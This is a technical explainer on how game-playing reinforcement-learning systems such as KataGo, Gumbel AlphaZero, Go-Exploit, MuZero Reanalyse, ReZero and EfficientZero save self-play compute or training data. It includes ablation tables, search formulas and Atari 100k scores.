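AlphaZero's network receives little besides the stones and the recent moves. KataGo's also receives a few facts that a short program can compute exactly. The extra inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points), stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder (a chain of forced moves that may run across the whole board), and areas that no sequence of enemy moves can capture. Another input is a number that shows which final scores are possible given the board size and the second player's compensation points. KataGo also has two small rules that end finished games sooner. None of this is strategic advice, but the extra inputs spare the network from learning to compute these facts.

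The last change is to the size of the network. KataGo started with a small network and trained each larger one in parallel on the same games, switching to the larger one when its average loss had caught up with the smaller one's. Leela Zero had done the same.

| Network (blocks × channels) | Compute per evaluation | In use (days) | Positions recorded | Elo, with ELF near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
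| 6 × 96 | 0.04 | 0 to 0.75 | 23 million | −1,276 |
| 10 × 128 | 0.125 | 0.75 to 1.75 | 32 million | −850 |
| 15 × 192 | 0.42 | 1.75 to 7.5 | 85 million | −329 |
| 20 × 256 | 1 | 7.5 to 19 | 101 million | +76 |

The first network played like a strong amateur after 18 hours, and Wu rates the third as superhuman. Each recorded position represents about four moves, which together use about 900 playouts under the early caps and 1,600 under the later ones. From these figures, the same games would have taken an estimated 1.55 times as much self-play compute if the largest network had made every evaluation. Starting with smaller networks saves a much larger share of the compute in a shorter run, since the games played before the switch at 7.5 days would have taken three times as much.

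### What the ablations measured

Wu ran an *ablation*, a training run with one component removed, for each technique except the growing networks. Each run took about two days, and he compared them all after self-play equivalent to 2.5 billion evaluations of the 20-block network.

| Component removed | Kind | Elo at 2.5 billion evaluations | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | | 1,329 | 1.00 |
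| Playout cap randomisation | general | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | general | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | general | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Opponent-reply target | general | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | Go-specific | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | Go-specific | 1,168 | 1.55 |

The factor is the extra self-play needed to reach the same strength. Without global pooling, KataGo needed 2.5 billion evaluations to reach 1,153 Elo, while the full program needed about 1.6 billion. The Elo differences look large relative to the factors because strength was rising fast at this stage. The table implies that doubling the self-play added between 165 and 260 points.

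The six factors multiply to 9.1. The four general techniques contribute a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones a factor of 2.6. The division between the two groups is partly a matter of convention, since territory exists only in Go but predicting the parts of a result does not depend on Go. The paper reports results for the general techniques only in Go.

Multiplying also assumes that the techniques work independently, which removing one at a time cannot test. If two techniques provide some of the same benefit, removing either one has little effect while the other remains, so the product will be too low. The product will be too high if two techniques work only in combination, because the ablations count their joint benefit twice. A run with all six removed would have measured their combined effect directly, but Wu reports none.

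The product of the six factors, 9.1, falls short of 50 by a factor of 5.5, probably partly because the ablations were short. They lasted two days, which is about 7% of the main run's self-play GPU time, and three of the techniques (global pooling, forced playouts with pruning, and the opponent-reply target) helped little at first and more as the runs went on. The product would reach 50 if each factor were only a third larger.

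KataGo's growing networks explain some of the rest. Every ablation run used them, so the ablations did not measure their effect. ELF's longer searches may also have contributed, since ELF used 1,600 playouts a move and the longest fixed search among the ablations was 600. Wu also names differences in infrastructure and implementation, which he could not measure without thousands of GPUs. To the extent that such differences contributed, the fiftyfold figure reflects inefficiencies in ELF as well as improvements in KataGo.

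The factor of 50 also divides into less compute per move and fewer moves. ELF made about 1,280 evaluations per move, after a 20% reduction for stored evaluations. KataGo made the equivalent of at most about 230 evaluations of the 20-block network per move, allowing for its short searches and small early networks. KataGo therefore used at least 5.5 times less compute per move and needed at most about nine times fewer moves. Quoting "fifty times" as a gain in sample efficiency would overstate the gain at least fivefold.

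### KataGo after the paper

KataGo has changed a good deal since 2020, but its developers have published no later ablation on the scale of the first. Several of the later improvements were to its search. *KataGo v1.7.0 is released*, a forum post by Wu (username lightvector), describes a change to the tree search worth perhaps 20 to 60 Elo points with many different networks. His later announcement, *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, reports a gain of about 75 points from that version's search improvements with the same network. These figures measure playing strength. Better search should also produce better training targets, but neither post includes an estimate of how much self-play it saves.

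KataGo also changed its network. Its *Releases* page describes a design with nested bottlenecks, in which each block narrows the data to fewer channels, does most of its computation there and widens it again. The page says these networks train faster and learn more effectively than the old ones, but gives no figure for the gain. An 18-block version, trained for a tournament in 2022, was about as strong as the project's 60-block networks and ran faster on many machines. The main training run, which by then used volunteers' computers, switched to the new design in March 2023, according to KataGo's training site. In 2026 the program added support for transformers, the type of network used in language models. The developers say transformers are generally much stronger for the same compute.

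Small networks have improved as well. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists one from April 2025, with 6 blocks of 64 channels, that may match or beat many of the project's old 10-block networks at equal playouts. By the blocks-and-channels rule, it needs about a seventh as much arithmetic per evaluation as they do. According to the page, such a shallow network may misjudge very large groups because it has too few layers to take in the whole board. It was also "heavily optimized" for 19 × 19, and needing little arithmetic per evaluation does not mean that it took little compute to train.

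### Gumbel search with few playouts

KataGo cuts the average search to a few hundred playouts but still uses full searches for its policy targets. Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant from DeepMind, changes the search so that even a few playouts can produce a useful policy target. Gumbel MuZero does the same with a learned model in place of the game's rules.

AlphaZero's policy targets are visit counts, which are crude when there are few visits. With 16 playouts and 200 legal moves, most moves get no visits and so a target of zero, even if they are good. Where the few visits go depends mainly on the network's own probabilities and the added noise, so the targets are not guaranteed to be better than the network's original policy.

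The Gumbel method starts by drawing a random number $g(a)$ for each move $a$ from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right-hand tail. If $\ell(a)$ is the logarithm of the network's probability for $a$, the move with the highest $g(a) + \ell(a)$ is a random draw from the network's policy, and the moves with the $m$ highest sums are a random draw of $m$ different moves from that policy. The search then does the following:

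1. Take the $m$ moves with the highest $g(a) + \ell(a)$.
2. Divide the playouts among them in rounds, dropping the worse half after each round. With 16 playouts and four moves, each move gets two playouts, and then the best two get four more each.
3. Play the surviving move with the highest $g(a) + \ell(a) + \sigma(q(a))$, where $q(a)$ is the value that the search found and $\sigma$ is an increasing function.

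If the values are correct, the move chosen in this way is on average at least as good as one drawn from the network's policy. Let $a_0$ be the move with the highest $g + \ell$, which is such a draw, and let $a^*$ be the move that the search plays. Since $a^*$ has the highest total,

$$g(a^*) + \ell(a^*) + \sigma(q(a^*)) \;\ge\; g(a_0) + \ell(a_0) + \sigma(q(a_0))$$

But $g(a_0) + \ell(a_0)$ is at least as large as $g(a^*) + \ell(a^*)$, so the inequality can hold only if $\sigma(q(a^*)) \ge \sigma(q(a_0))$, and therefore $q(a^*) \ge q(a_0)$. The argument works for any number of playouts. In practice the values are estimates, and a search of 16 playouts estimates them poorly.

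The method replaces visit counts in the training target with the network's own probabilities, raised or lowered according to $\sigma(q(a))$, and fills in an estimate for moves the search never tried. KataGo's pruning goes part of the way by correcting the counts after the search.

AlphaZero's Go run made about 2.4 trillion evaluations in self-play. At 16 playouts a move instead of 800, the same games would take about 49 billion evaluations, and total computation, including training, would fall more than fortyfold. Training would then account for about 15% of the computation, up from well under 1%. These estimates assume that the run would need no more games than before, which is doubtful for a game like Go, where deep search finds things that shallow search does not. The method is also used outside the laboratory. Gomocup (2026), a tournament for programs that play five in a row, lists an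 entrant called SkyZero that uses Gumbel AlphaZero.

### Starting games from the middle

Playout cap randomisation gets more game results from a given number of playouts. Another approach is to start some games partway through, which gets more results from a given number of moves. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, call their version Go-Exploit. It keeps an archive of positions and starts each self-play game from the normal opening position with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise from a position drawn at random from the archive.

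If a full game lasts 60 moves and archived positions are on average halfway through, a game restarted from one lasts 30 moves on average and still yields a result. If every game were restarted this way, the same number of searches would yield twice as many results. The results would also be more independent of one another, because fewer positions would share each one.

Restarts also help with exploration. AlphaZero picks moves at random only near the start of a game and then plays the move with the most visits, so its late positions vary little. More randomness throughout the game would fix this, but it would also weaken play and make the results misleading. Go-Exploit gets its variety from the starting positions, so it can play the rest of the game with less deliberate randomness.

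Trudeau and Bowling tried four versions of the archive. Two store positions that occurred in self-play games, one keeping all of them and the other only the most recent. The other two store positions from the search tree, including many that no game reached, because the network's estimates for these positions influence the choice of move. One of these keeps a random selection from the whole run, and the other keeps the most recent positions.

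In tests on Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, run for 600 and 900 learning steps respectively, Go-Exploit beat the AlphaZero baseline both in direct play and in win rate against fixed opponents over the course of training. It also learned faster than a version that chose starting positions as KataGo does, and adding KataGo's other techniques improved it further. KataGo restarts games only rarely. It branches off 5% of them early to create unusual openings, and tries an alternative move in 2.5% of positions.

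They measure sample efficiency as the average win rate over a fixed number of learning steps, each of which follows a set number of new training positions. This measure doesn't count the samples needed to reach a set strength, so it cannot yield a multiple like KataGo's. For the versions that store positions from play, almost all of the gain should carry over to compute, since each position still takes one search. The versions that store positions from the search tree run extra games from the opening position to fill the archive, and a fair comparison has to include the compute for those games. Results from a 9 × 9 board also don't show how much the method would save on a full-size one, where games are several times longer.

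Go-Exploit draws from its archive uniformly, so it is as likely to pick a position the network already evaluates well as one it misjudges. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* proposes branching from the positions where the result is most uncertain, as measured by how often the value label changes. At each of these positions, the method plays out the search's second choice as well as its first, then combines the results into a less noisy value target. The extra branches require their own searches, so the method saves compute only if the better targets reduce the number of games needed by enough to offset those searches.

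## Reusing old experience: MuZero Reanalyse

KataGo, Gumbel AlphaZero and Go-Exploit all change how a program plays its games. A program can also go back to positions it has already played and search them again. Its network improves during training, so a new search from an old position usually gives a better policy target than the original search. DeepMind introduced this method with MuZero and called it *Reanalyse*. It reduces the number of new samples a run needs, but each repeated search takes about as much computation as a search made during play.

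### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero could search a stored Go position again at any time, because the rules of Go apply to any position. Atari games come with no such rules, and nobody can put a robot back exactly where it was an hour ago. MuZero avoids the problem by searching inside a model that it learns from experience. The model has three parts, which train together:

- The *representation* function, $s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t)$, turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a grid of numbers. In Atari its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
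- The *dynamics* function, $r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction* function, $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$, gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

A search runs $h$ once to create the root of the tree. Each playout then calls $g$ and $f$ at most once each. The program therefore needs only the stored observations and actions and its current weights to search a stored position.

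In training, the program picks a stored position and runs the model $K = 5$ steps ahead, using the actions that the agent really took. It then minimises

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\, p_t^{k}) + l^{v}(z_{t+k},\, v_t^{k}) \Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^{r}(u_{t+k},\, r_t^{k})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy found by search, $z$ is the value target, $u$ is the real reward, and $l^p$, $l^v$ and $l^r$ measure the errors. The loss has no term for reproducing the picture, so the hidden state can leave out anything that does not help to predict rewards, values and good moves.

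The quality of a repeated search depends on this model's accuracy. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and its learned model worked as well as the real rules did for AlphaZero. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about 100 playouts a move, probably because the model was less accurate there.

### The algorithm, and how it differs from replay

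The first MuZero paper covers Reanalyse in a short appendix. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, set it out in full. Each network update repeats the following steps for every example in the batch:

1. Draw a stored position $t$. In Atari, the program favours positions where the search value and the observed return disagree most.
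2. Run the representation function on the observations up to $t$, which gives the hidden state $s^0$.
3. For each $i$ from 0 to 5:
   - run the representation function on the stored observations up to $t+i$, and search from there with the current weights, to get a new policy target $\pi$ and a new value estimate $\nu$;
   - predict a policy and a value from $s^i$;
   - apply the dynamics function to $s^i$ and the stored action, to get a predicted reward and the next hidden state $s^{i+1}$.
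4. Compute the loss from the predictions, the new targets and the recorded rewards.
5. Adjust the weights.

Step 3 uses two hidden states for the same moment. The search starts from a state based on the agent's actual observation at $t+i$, while the predictions start from the state the model computed by rolling forward from $t$. Training therefore pushes the predictions from the rolled-forward states to match the results of a search from the observed ones. The algorithm never chooses an action, because the stored game already contains them.

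As written, the algorithm runs six searches for each training example. A practical system can run far fewer because neighbouring examples overlap and can share results. In DeepMind's design, the machines that play the games also do the repeated searches, and the learner needs no changes.

Ordinary replay also trains on a stored position many times, but with the same target each time. Suppose that early in training a search in Ms. Pac-Man gave "left" 30 of its 50 playouts, so the stored target is 0.6. Much later, the network has learned that a ghost usually comes from that side. Replay would still train it towards 0.6, whereas Reanalyse would search the position again, perhaps give "left" only four of the 50 playouts, and train the network towards 0.08. Schrittwieser and colleagues used replay and Reanalyse together in all their 2021 experiments, since the two effects are independent.

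Reanalyse needs more computation per example because it runs a new search. By the earlier estimate for MuZero's Atari runs, replaying an example with its old target takes about 1.2 times the chip time of generating one move. A new search adds about one more move's worth, since the network and the search take up nearly all of the time for a move, and this brings the total to about 2.2.

### Which targets suffer from old data

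Off-policy data, collected by older versions of the agent, harms some targets more than others.

The policy target remains valid for old data because it comes from a new search of the position, not from what the old agent did next. The reward target is usually valid too, because the environment responds to an action in a given state the same way whichever agent takes it. But the model cannot learn the reward for an action that no version of the agent tried, which limits how far a search can improve on past play.

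The value target is more exposed. In Atari, it adds up $n$ real rewards and then an estimate of the value of the position reached:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^{n}\, \nu_{t+n}$$

Suppose the ball is falling in a stored Breakout position, and the old agent misses it four steps later. The current agent would have hit it, and a new search estimates the position's value at 30. After the miss, the value is only 20. With $n = 5$, no points scored and $\gamma = 0.997$, the value target is $0.997^5 \times 20$, or 19.7. Re-estimating the last term with the newest network does not help, because that term is the value of a position the current agent would not have reached.

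With $n = 0$ the target is the search value of the stored position, 30 in the example, and no longer depends on the old agent's actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) compared the two choices on 57 Atari games, in runs where 99.5% of the searches were repeats on stored data. Even then, $n = 5$ did better, with a median human-normalised score of 127% against 115% and a mean of 451% against 386%. They guess that relying on the network's own estimates too early does more harm than relying on an old agent's actions. The rewards were actually received, whereas a search value can be wrong in ways that only more experience would correct. They did use $n = 0$ for robot-control tasks with very little data, to prevent overfitting.

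Old data also affects the model that every search relies on. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents with Reanalyse on Breakout and two simple control tasks, then compared the model's predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. The predictions became less accurate as the policy being tested moved further from the one that had collected the data, which limits how much a search can improve on that policy. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem because the policy network's probabilities steer it towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. A program that keeps searching the same stored games should therefore improve less and less until it collects new ones.

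### The first version: 100 times fewer frames

MuZero Reanalyse, the version from 2019, differed from the original Atari agent in several settings at once:

| | MuZero | MuZero Reanalyse |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 20 billion | 200 million |
| Updates with a policy target from a new search | none | 80% |
| Samples drawn per state | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Real rewards in the value target ($n$) | 10 | 5 |
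| Weight of the value loss | 1 | 0.25 |
| Network updates | 1 million | 1 million |
| Training time | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Median score | 2,041% | 731% |
| Mean score | 4,999% | 2,169% |

Schrittwieser and colleagues made most of the other changes to use each sample more often without overfitting the value function. They also took the last term of the value target from a *target network*, a recent copy of the weights that changes only at intervals, to keep the target more stable. They did not test the changes separately, so the table does not show how much the new searches contributed.

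The setting of 2.0 samples per state is hard to reconcile with the size of the run. At four frames a step, 200 million frames are 50 million steps, and a million batches of 1,024 examples would use each step about 20 times. The setting may count every re-searched copy of a state as a separate state. The frame and batch totals are a better guide for reproducing the run.

At 200 million frames, MuZero Reanalyse's 731% was well above the best earlier result in the paper's comparison, 431% for LASER, an agent that does not use a learned model. If MuZero and MuZero Reanalyse each ran on 40 chips for 12 hours, using fewer frames saved no chip time.

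### Trading frames for searches

Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) trained on 57 Atari games at three settings of the *Reanalyse fraction*, the share of search targets that come from stored positions instead of new play. At 0% every target comes from new play, and at 100% the program never interacts with the environment. The experiments changed only this fraction and held the number of updates and the total number of searches constant.

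The paper does not state the total number of searches, but we can infer it from the frame counts. Two billion frames are 500 million steps, and if those account for half the searches, the total is 1 billion. The other two settings give the same total.

| Reanalyse fraction | Frames per game | Searches during play | Repeated searches | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 500 million | 500 million | 1,332% | 4,094% |
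| 95% | 200 million | 50 million | 950 million | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 99.5% | 20 million | 5 million | 995 million | 127% | 451% |

The program replaces each search it no longer makes during play with a search of a stored position. In the earlier cost formula, $S$ falls and $R$ rises by the same amount, so the only saving is the emulator's work, which is tiny. Going from 2 billion frames to 20 million divides the number of steps by 100 but multiplies the compute per step by about 100. Reanalyse therefore saved data here but no compute, and the scores fell.

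The first tenfold cut in frames lowered the median by about a quarter, while the second lowered it by 87%. In Ms. Pac-Man, where Schrittwieser and colleagues tried more settings, each equal gain in score required multiplying the data by about the same factor. A search during play also does more for learning than a repeated search of an old position. Both produce a policy target, but the search during play also adds a new position that reflects the agent's current skill. When the emulator takes almost no compute to run, the 50% setting is the best of the three because it gives the highest score for the same compute. The higher fractions make sense when new frames are hard to collect or limited, as in EfficientZero, which builds on Reanalyse to learn from two hours of play.

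These scores are not directly comparable with the 2019 results, because by 2021 the program had a redesigned network and a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes of weights. At 200 million frames, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) measured a median of 693% with the old network and optimiser and 1,006% with the new ones. The improvement over the 2019 score of 731% at the same number of frames therefore came from the network and the optimiser. The original agent's 2,041% also took about 5 billion searches, five times as many as any run in the table.

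### Learning without playing

At a Reanalyse fraction of 100%, the program learns from a fixed set of recorded games. Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) called this version MuZero Unplugged and tested it on 46 Atari games, using 200 million frames per game recorded from DQN, the successor of the 2013 Atari agent. MuZero Unplugged reached a median score of 265%, compared with 156% for the strongest rival method and 54% for a network of the same design that only imitated the recorded actions. It matched or beat DQN in 44 of the 46 games.

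The 265% is a median score on a scale where 100% is the level of the DQN agent that made the recordings, as the scores for individual games confirm. Because it is not human-normalised, the 265% cannot be compared with the 1,006% that MuZero reached when it played its own 200 million frames.

Part of the gain came from searching during the test games. Without that search, when the program took its moves directly from the policy network, its median was 203%, still well above the rival method. So most of the improvement was in the network, which had learned it from repeated searches of games played by a weaker agent.

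For robot-control tasks, Schrittwieser and colleagues made one change so that the search always examines the recorded action. Actions in these tasks are continuous, so the search can examine only a sample of them, drawn from the policy network. A new network would almost never sample the actions in somebody else's recordings, so the search could not identify them as good. Including the recorded action raised the score on a simulated humanoid running task from 3 to 633 out of 1,000.

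### Making repeated searches cheaper

Reanalyse would save compute as well as data if a repeated search took less work than a new one. A stored game makes this possible, because the program already knows which position came next. Xuan, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ReZero*, use this by searching each stored sequence backwards. The search of position $t+1$ gives it a value, $m_{t+1}$. When the program then searches position $t$, it does not need to explore the move that the agent really played, because that move leads to position $t+1$. It gives the move a fixed score of

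$$r_t + \gamma\, m_{t+1}$$

and ends a playout as soon as the playout selects it. The other moves keep their usual selection scores. The saving is largest when the agent played the best move, since that is where an ordinary search spends most of its playouts. In Pong, the method reduced the calls to the dynamics function from 256 to 122 over 100 training iterations, and the average time for a search from 1.08 to 0.69 milliseconds.

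When searching backwards, the positions in a sequence must be searched one after another, so the GPU gets smaller batches and runs less efficiently. Xuan and colleagues solved this by searching the entire buffer again at intervals, 2,000 positions at a time, and keeping the targets fixed in between. They also removed the search from play, so the agent draws its actions directly from the policy network and a new step takes about one evaluation instead of a whole search.

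They compared this system with MuZero on the same hardware, for the same 100,000 environment steps:

| Task | MuZero (hours) | ReZero (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Breakout | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Seaquest | 10.1 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Connect Four | 9.1 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 15.3 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

The speed-up was two- to fourfold on most of 26 Atari games, with scores about as good as MuZero's or better. ReZero improves compute efficiency and leaves sample efficiency roughly unchanged, while Reanalyse does the opposite. But Xuan and colleagues ran these tests with a single worker. Part of the speed-up comes from larger GPU batches, and a system like DeepMind's, with separate machines for search, may already have much of that benefit.

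Other recent work speeds up the search itself, which would help both new and repeated searches. *TransZero* (2025) describes a version of MuZero that uses a transformer to add whole layers of the tree at once instead of one position at a time. In a small grid-world task, it needed four playouts a move where MuZero needed 25, and it finished training 2.5 times faster. In Lunar Lander, a simple landing game, it was 11 times faster. Sample efficiency was about the same as MuZero's in both. The savings in arithmetic may be smaller than these savings in time, because a GPU can evaluate many positions together in little more time than it takes to evaluate one.

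The same caution applies to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026), which tests a search for AlphaZero-style programs that explores the tree level by level. The search chooses positions using only the policy network's probabilities and does not adapt to results along the way. This makes each playout less well targeted, but lets the network evaluate positions in large batches. The search was often more than 40 times faster than the usual one from a single position, but only about three times faster when both searched many positions at once. The threefold figure is the relevant one for Reanalyse, which always has many stored positions to search. In Connect Four, Othello and Dots-and-Boxes, networks trained with the new search matched the usual ones in about a third of the training time.

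## Learning an Atari game from two hours of play: EfficientZero

Reanalyse alone is not enough for a high score on Atari 100k. With 20 million frames per game, MuZero reached a median human-normalised score of 1.27 over 57 games. Atari 100k allows 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play, which is 50 times fewer. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained their own version of MuZero Reanalyse on the benchmark's 26 games and got a median of 0.227. They then built EfficientZero by changing how the agent trains its model, predicts rewards and sets its value targets. It reached a median of 1.090 with the same amount of play.

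### SimPLe, the benchmark's first agent

Kaiser and colleagues set the 100,000-step budget for SimPLe, an agent that learns a model to predict the next video frame from recent frames and an action. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, then trains a policy on play inside the model. SimPLe beat the human tester in two of the 26 games, Crazy Climber and Krull. Its median score was 0.144 and its mean was 0.443.

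A model that predicts video has to get every pixel right, including the many that don't affect the score. A policy that trains only inside the model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by repeating a move that the model wrongly rewards. Later work cast doubt on whether SimPLe needed a model. Rainbow, a descendant of DQN with no learned model, reached a median of 0.204 after researchers tuned it for the small budget, although its mean was only 0.264.

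### Comparing the predicted state with the real one

MuZero's model learns only from errors in its predicted rewards, values and moves, not from predicting pixels. These signals are weak because rewards are zero at most steps of many games, and the early value and policy targets come from searches in a model that is still poor. They are enough to train the model over billions of frames, but not over 100,000 steps.

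Ye and colleagues found a much richer signal in data the agent already had. MuZero's dynamics function $g$ predicts the hidden state that will follow an action. One step later the real picture arrives, and the representation function $h$ turns that into a hidden state too:

$$s_t = h(o_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = h(o_{t+1})$$

The predicted state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and the state $s_{t+1}$ describe the same moment, so they should match, but MuZero never compares them. EfficientZero adds a *consistency loss* that does:

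$$l^{\text{sim}} = -\cos\!\Big(\mathrm{sg}\big(P_1(s_{t+1})\big),\; P_2\big(P_1(\hat{s}_{t+1})\big)\Big), \qquad \cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small networks that transform the states before the comparison. (One version of the paper prints them in the reverse order, but its supplement applies $P_1$ first.) The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats the state computed from the real picture as a fixed target, so training moves the prediction towards it. Without it, the network could make the two states match perfectly by giving every picture the same state.

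A hidden state in EfficientZero is a grid of 6 × 6 points with 64 channels, or 2,304 numbers. Each recorded step therefore gives the model thousands of numbers to match, even when the reward is zero. As in MuZero, training runs the model five steps ahead, and the comparison applies at each of them. The loss at each step is

$$l = l^{r} + l^{p} + 0.25\, l^{v} + 2\, l^{\text{sim}} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

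where $l^r$, $l^p$ and $l^v$ measure the errors in rewards, policy and value.

The loss takes its form from SimSiam, an image-recognition method that trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture. Ye and colleagues replaced the two copies with two consecutive screens and used the dynamics function to advance the first by one step. They also shifted each screen by up to four pixels and varied its brightness. In a test on eight games, removing these alterations lowered six scores and raised two, while removing the whole loss lowered all eight, mostly by a lot.

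To see what the consistency loss changed, the researchers froze two agents, one trained with it and one without, and trained a separate network to redraw the screen from each agent's hidden states. The network could redraw the current screen for both agents, but its pictures from predicted states were recognisable only for the agent trained with the loss. In the other agent, the dynamics function produced states unlike any that the representation function produces. The search works almost entirely on predicted states, so such a mismatch affects almost every playout.

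### Predicting the sum of the rewards

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses it loses a point. If the ball is heading for the right-hand side and the right-hand player stays still, anyone can see that the player will lose a point, but not on exactly which frame. MuZero's model has to predict the exact step because it predicts a separate reward for each one. Its predicted states also become less accurate further into the future, which makes the timing even harder to predict.

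The search does not need the timing. To judge an action, it adds up the predicted rewards along a path of $k$ steps and then the estimated value of the last position:

$$Q(s_t, a) = \big(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\, r_{t+k-1}\big) + \gamma^{k}\, v_{t+k}$$

Ye and colleagues call the first part, the discounted sum of rewards, the *value prefix*. EfficientZero predicts this sum directly from the whole sequence of states:

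$$\text{value prefix} = f(s_t, \hat{s}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{s}_{t+k-1})$$

A network that predicts each step separately may place the lost point on two neighbouring steps, or on neither, making the sum −2 or 0. EfficientZero's $f$ is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, so it can account for a point it has already counted. The stored data contains the real sum up to each step, so the LSTM gets a training target at every step. Training covers five steps, but search paths can be longer, so the program resets the LSTM's memory after every five.

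Ye and colleagues tested the idea on a fixed set of 100,000 Pong steps from a half-trained agent, training two networks on part of the set and testing them on the rest. The network that predicted individual rewards had a lower error on the training data than the network that predicted their sum. On the held-out data, its error five steps ahead was much larger than the other network's, because it had memorised the timing of particular points.

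### Shorter horizons for older data

The real rewards in MuZero's value target reflect the moves of a weaker agent when they come from an old game. This matters little when data is plentiful, because most samples are recent. But an agent limited to 100,000 steps has to keep using its earliest games throughout training.

EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards as a sample ages, and runs a new search to estimate the rest:

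$$z_t = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \gamma^{i} u_{t+i} + \gamma^{l}\, \nu^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+l}$$

Here $\nu^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+l}$ is the average value that a search with recent weights finds at the position $l$ steps later. The horizon $l$ depends on the sample's age in network updates:

$$l = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(5 - \left\lfloor \frac{T_{\text{now}} - T_{\text{collected}}}{0.3 \times 100{,}000} \right\rfloor,\; 1,\; 5\right)$$

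The brackets round down, and "clip" keeps the result between 1 and 5. A new sample uses five real rewards, and the number falls by one for every 30,000 updates of age. The formula allows a minimum of one, but no sample gets old enough to reach it in a run of 120,000 updates, so the lowest number used is two.

In the earlier Breakout example, the old agent missed the ball after four steps, and the position was worth 30 before the miss and 20 after. EfficientZero's discount factor is $0.997^4$, or about 0.988 per step, so with five real rewards the target is about 19. Once the sample is 60,000 updates old, the horizon is three steps, so the target stops one step before the miss. A new search there still gives a value near 30, which makes the target about 29.

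Schrittwieser and colleagues had compared using five real rewards with using none. This method is a compromise that uses five for fresh samples and at least one for older samples.

Ye and colleagues checked the targets in Up'n Down, a driving game. They took samples from different stages of training and compared each target with an estimate of the true value, which they got by playing on with the final agent. The correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569 for the oldest samples and from 0.441 to 0.397 for the newest.

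### Scores on the 26 games

| Agent | Environment steps per game | Mean | Median | Games above the human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 100,000 | 0.443 | 0.144 | 2 |
| MuZero (Ye and colleagues' version) | 100,000 | 0.562 | 0.227 | 5 |
| EfficientZero | 100,000 | 1.943 | 1.090 | 14 |
| DQN | 50 million | 2.20 | 0.959 | |

EfficientZero was the first agent to exceed the tester's level in both mean and median score with this budget. The comparison is fair in one important respect, since the testers also had about two hours to get used to each game. The individual game scores in the paper's main table give a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090. The running text prints 1.904 and 1.160 instead. Those figures match a table of game scores in one version of the appendix and probably come from an earlier set of runs.

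A few games dominate the mean. EfficientZero scored 414 in Breakout compared with the tester's 30.5, which is 14.3 on the normalised scale. The mean over the other 25 games is 1.45. The median is the average of the two middle scores, 1.02 for Q*bert and 1.16 for Pong.

In 12 games the agent stayed below the tester, often far below:

| Game | EfficientZero | Human tester | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
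| Private Eye | 97 | 69,571 | 0.001 |
| Seaquest | 1,100 | 42,055 | 0.025 |
| Chopper Command | 1,117 | 7,388 | 0.047 |
| Frostbite | 296 | 4,335 | 0.054 |
| Amidar | 149 | 1,720 | 0.083 |
| Alien | 809 | 7,128 | 0.084 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,281 | 6,952 | 0.147 |

In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, EfficientZero scored 21.8 in all three training runs, against the tester's 29.6. So did Ye and colleagues' MuZero and every version of EfficientZero with a component removed. The agent probably settled each time on the same simple behaviour and never improved on it.

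DQN's scores come from 200 million frames, 500 times the benchmark's budget. EfficientZero has the higher median and DQN the higher mean, so "about the same performance from 500 times less data" is a reasonable summary. But 500 is a ratio of budgets, and DQN may have reached its final level well before 200 million frames, which would make the reduction in data smaller. DQN was also a weak baseline for that amount of data by 2021. MuZero Reanalyse had already reached a median of 7.31 with 200 million frames, though over 57 games.

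### Removing one change at a time

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

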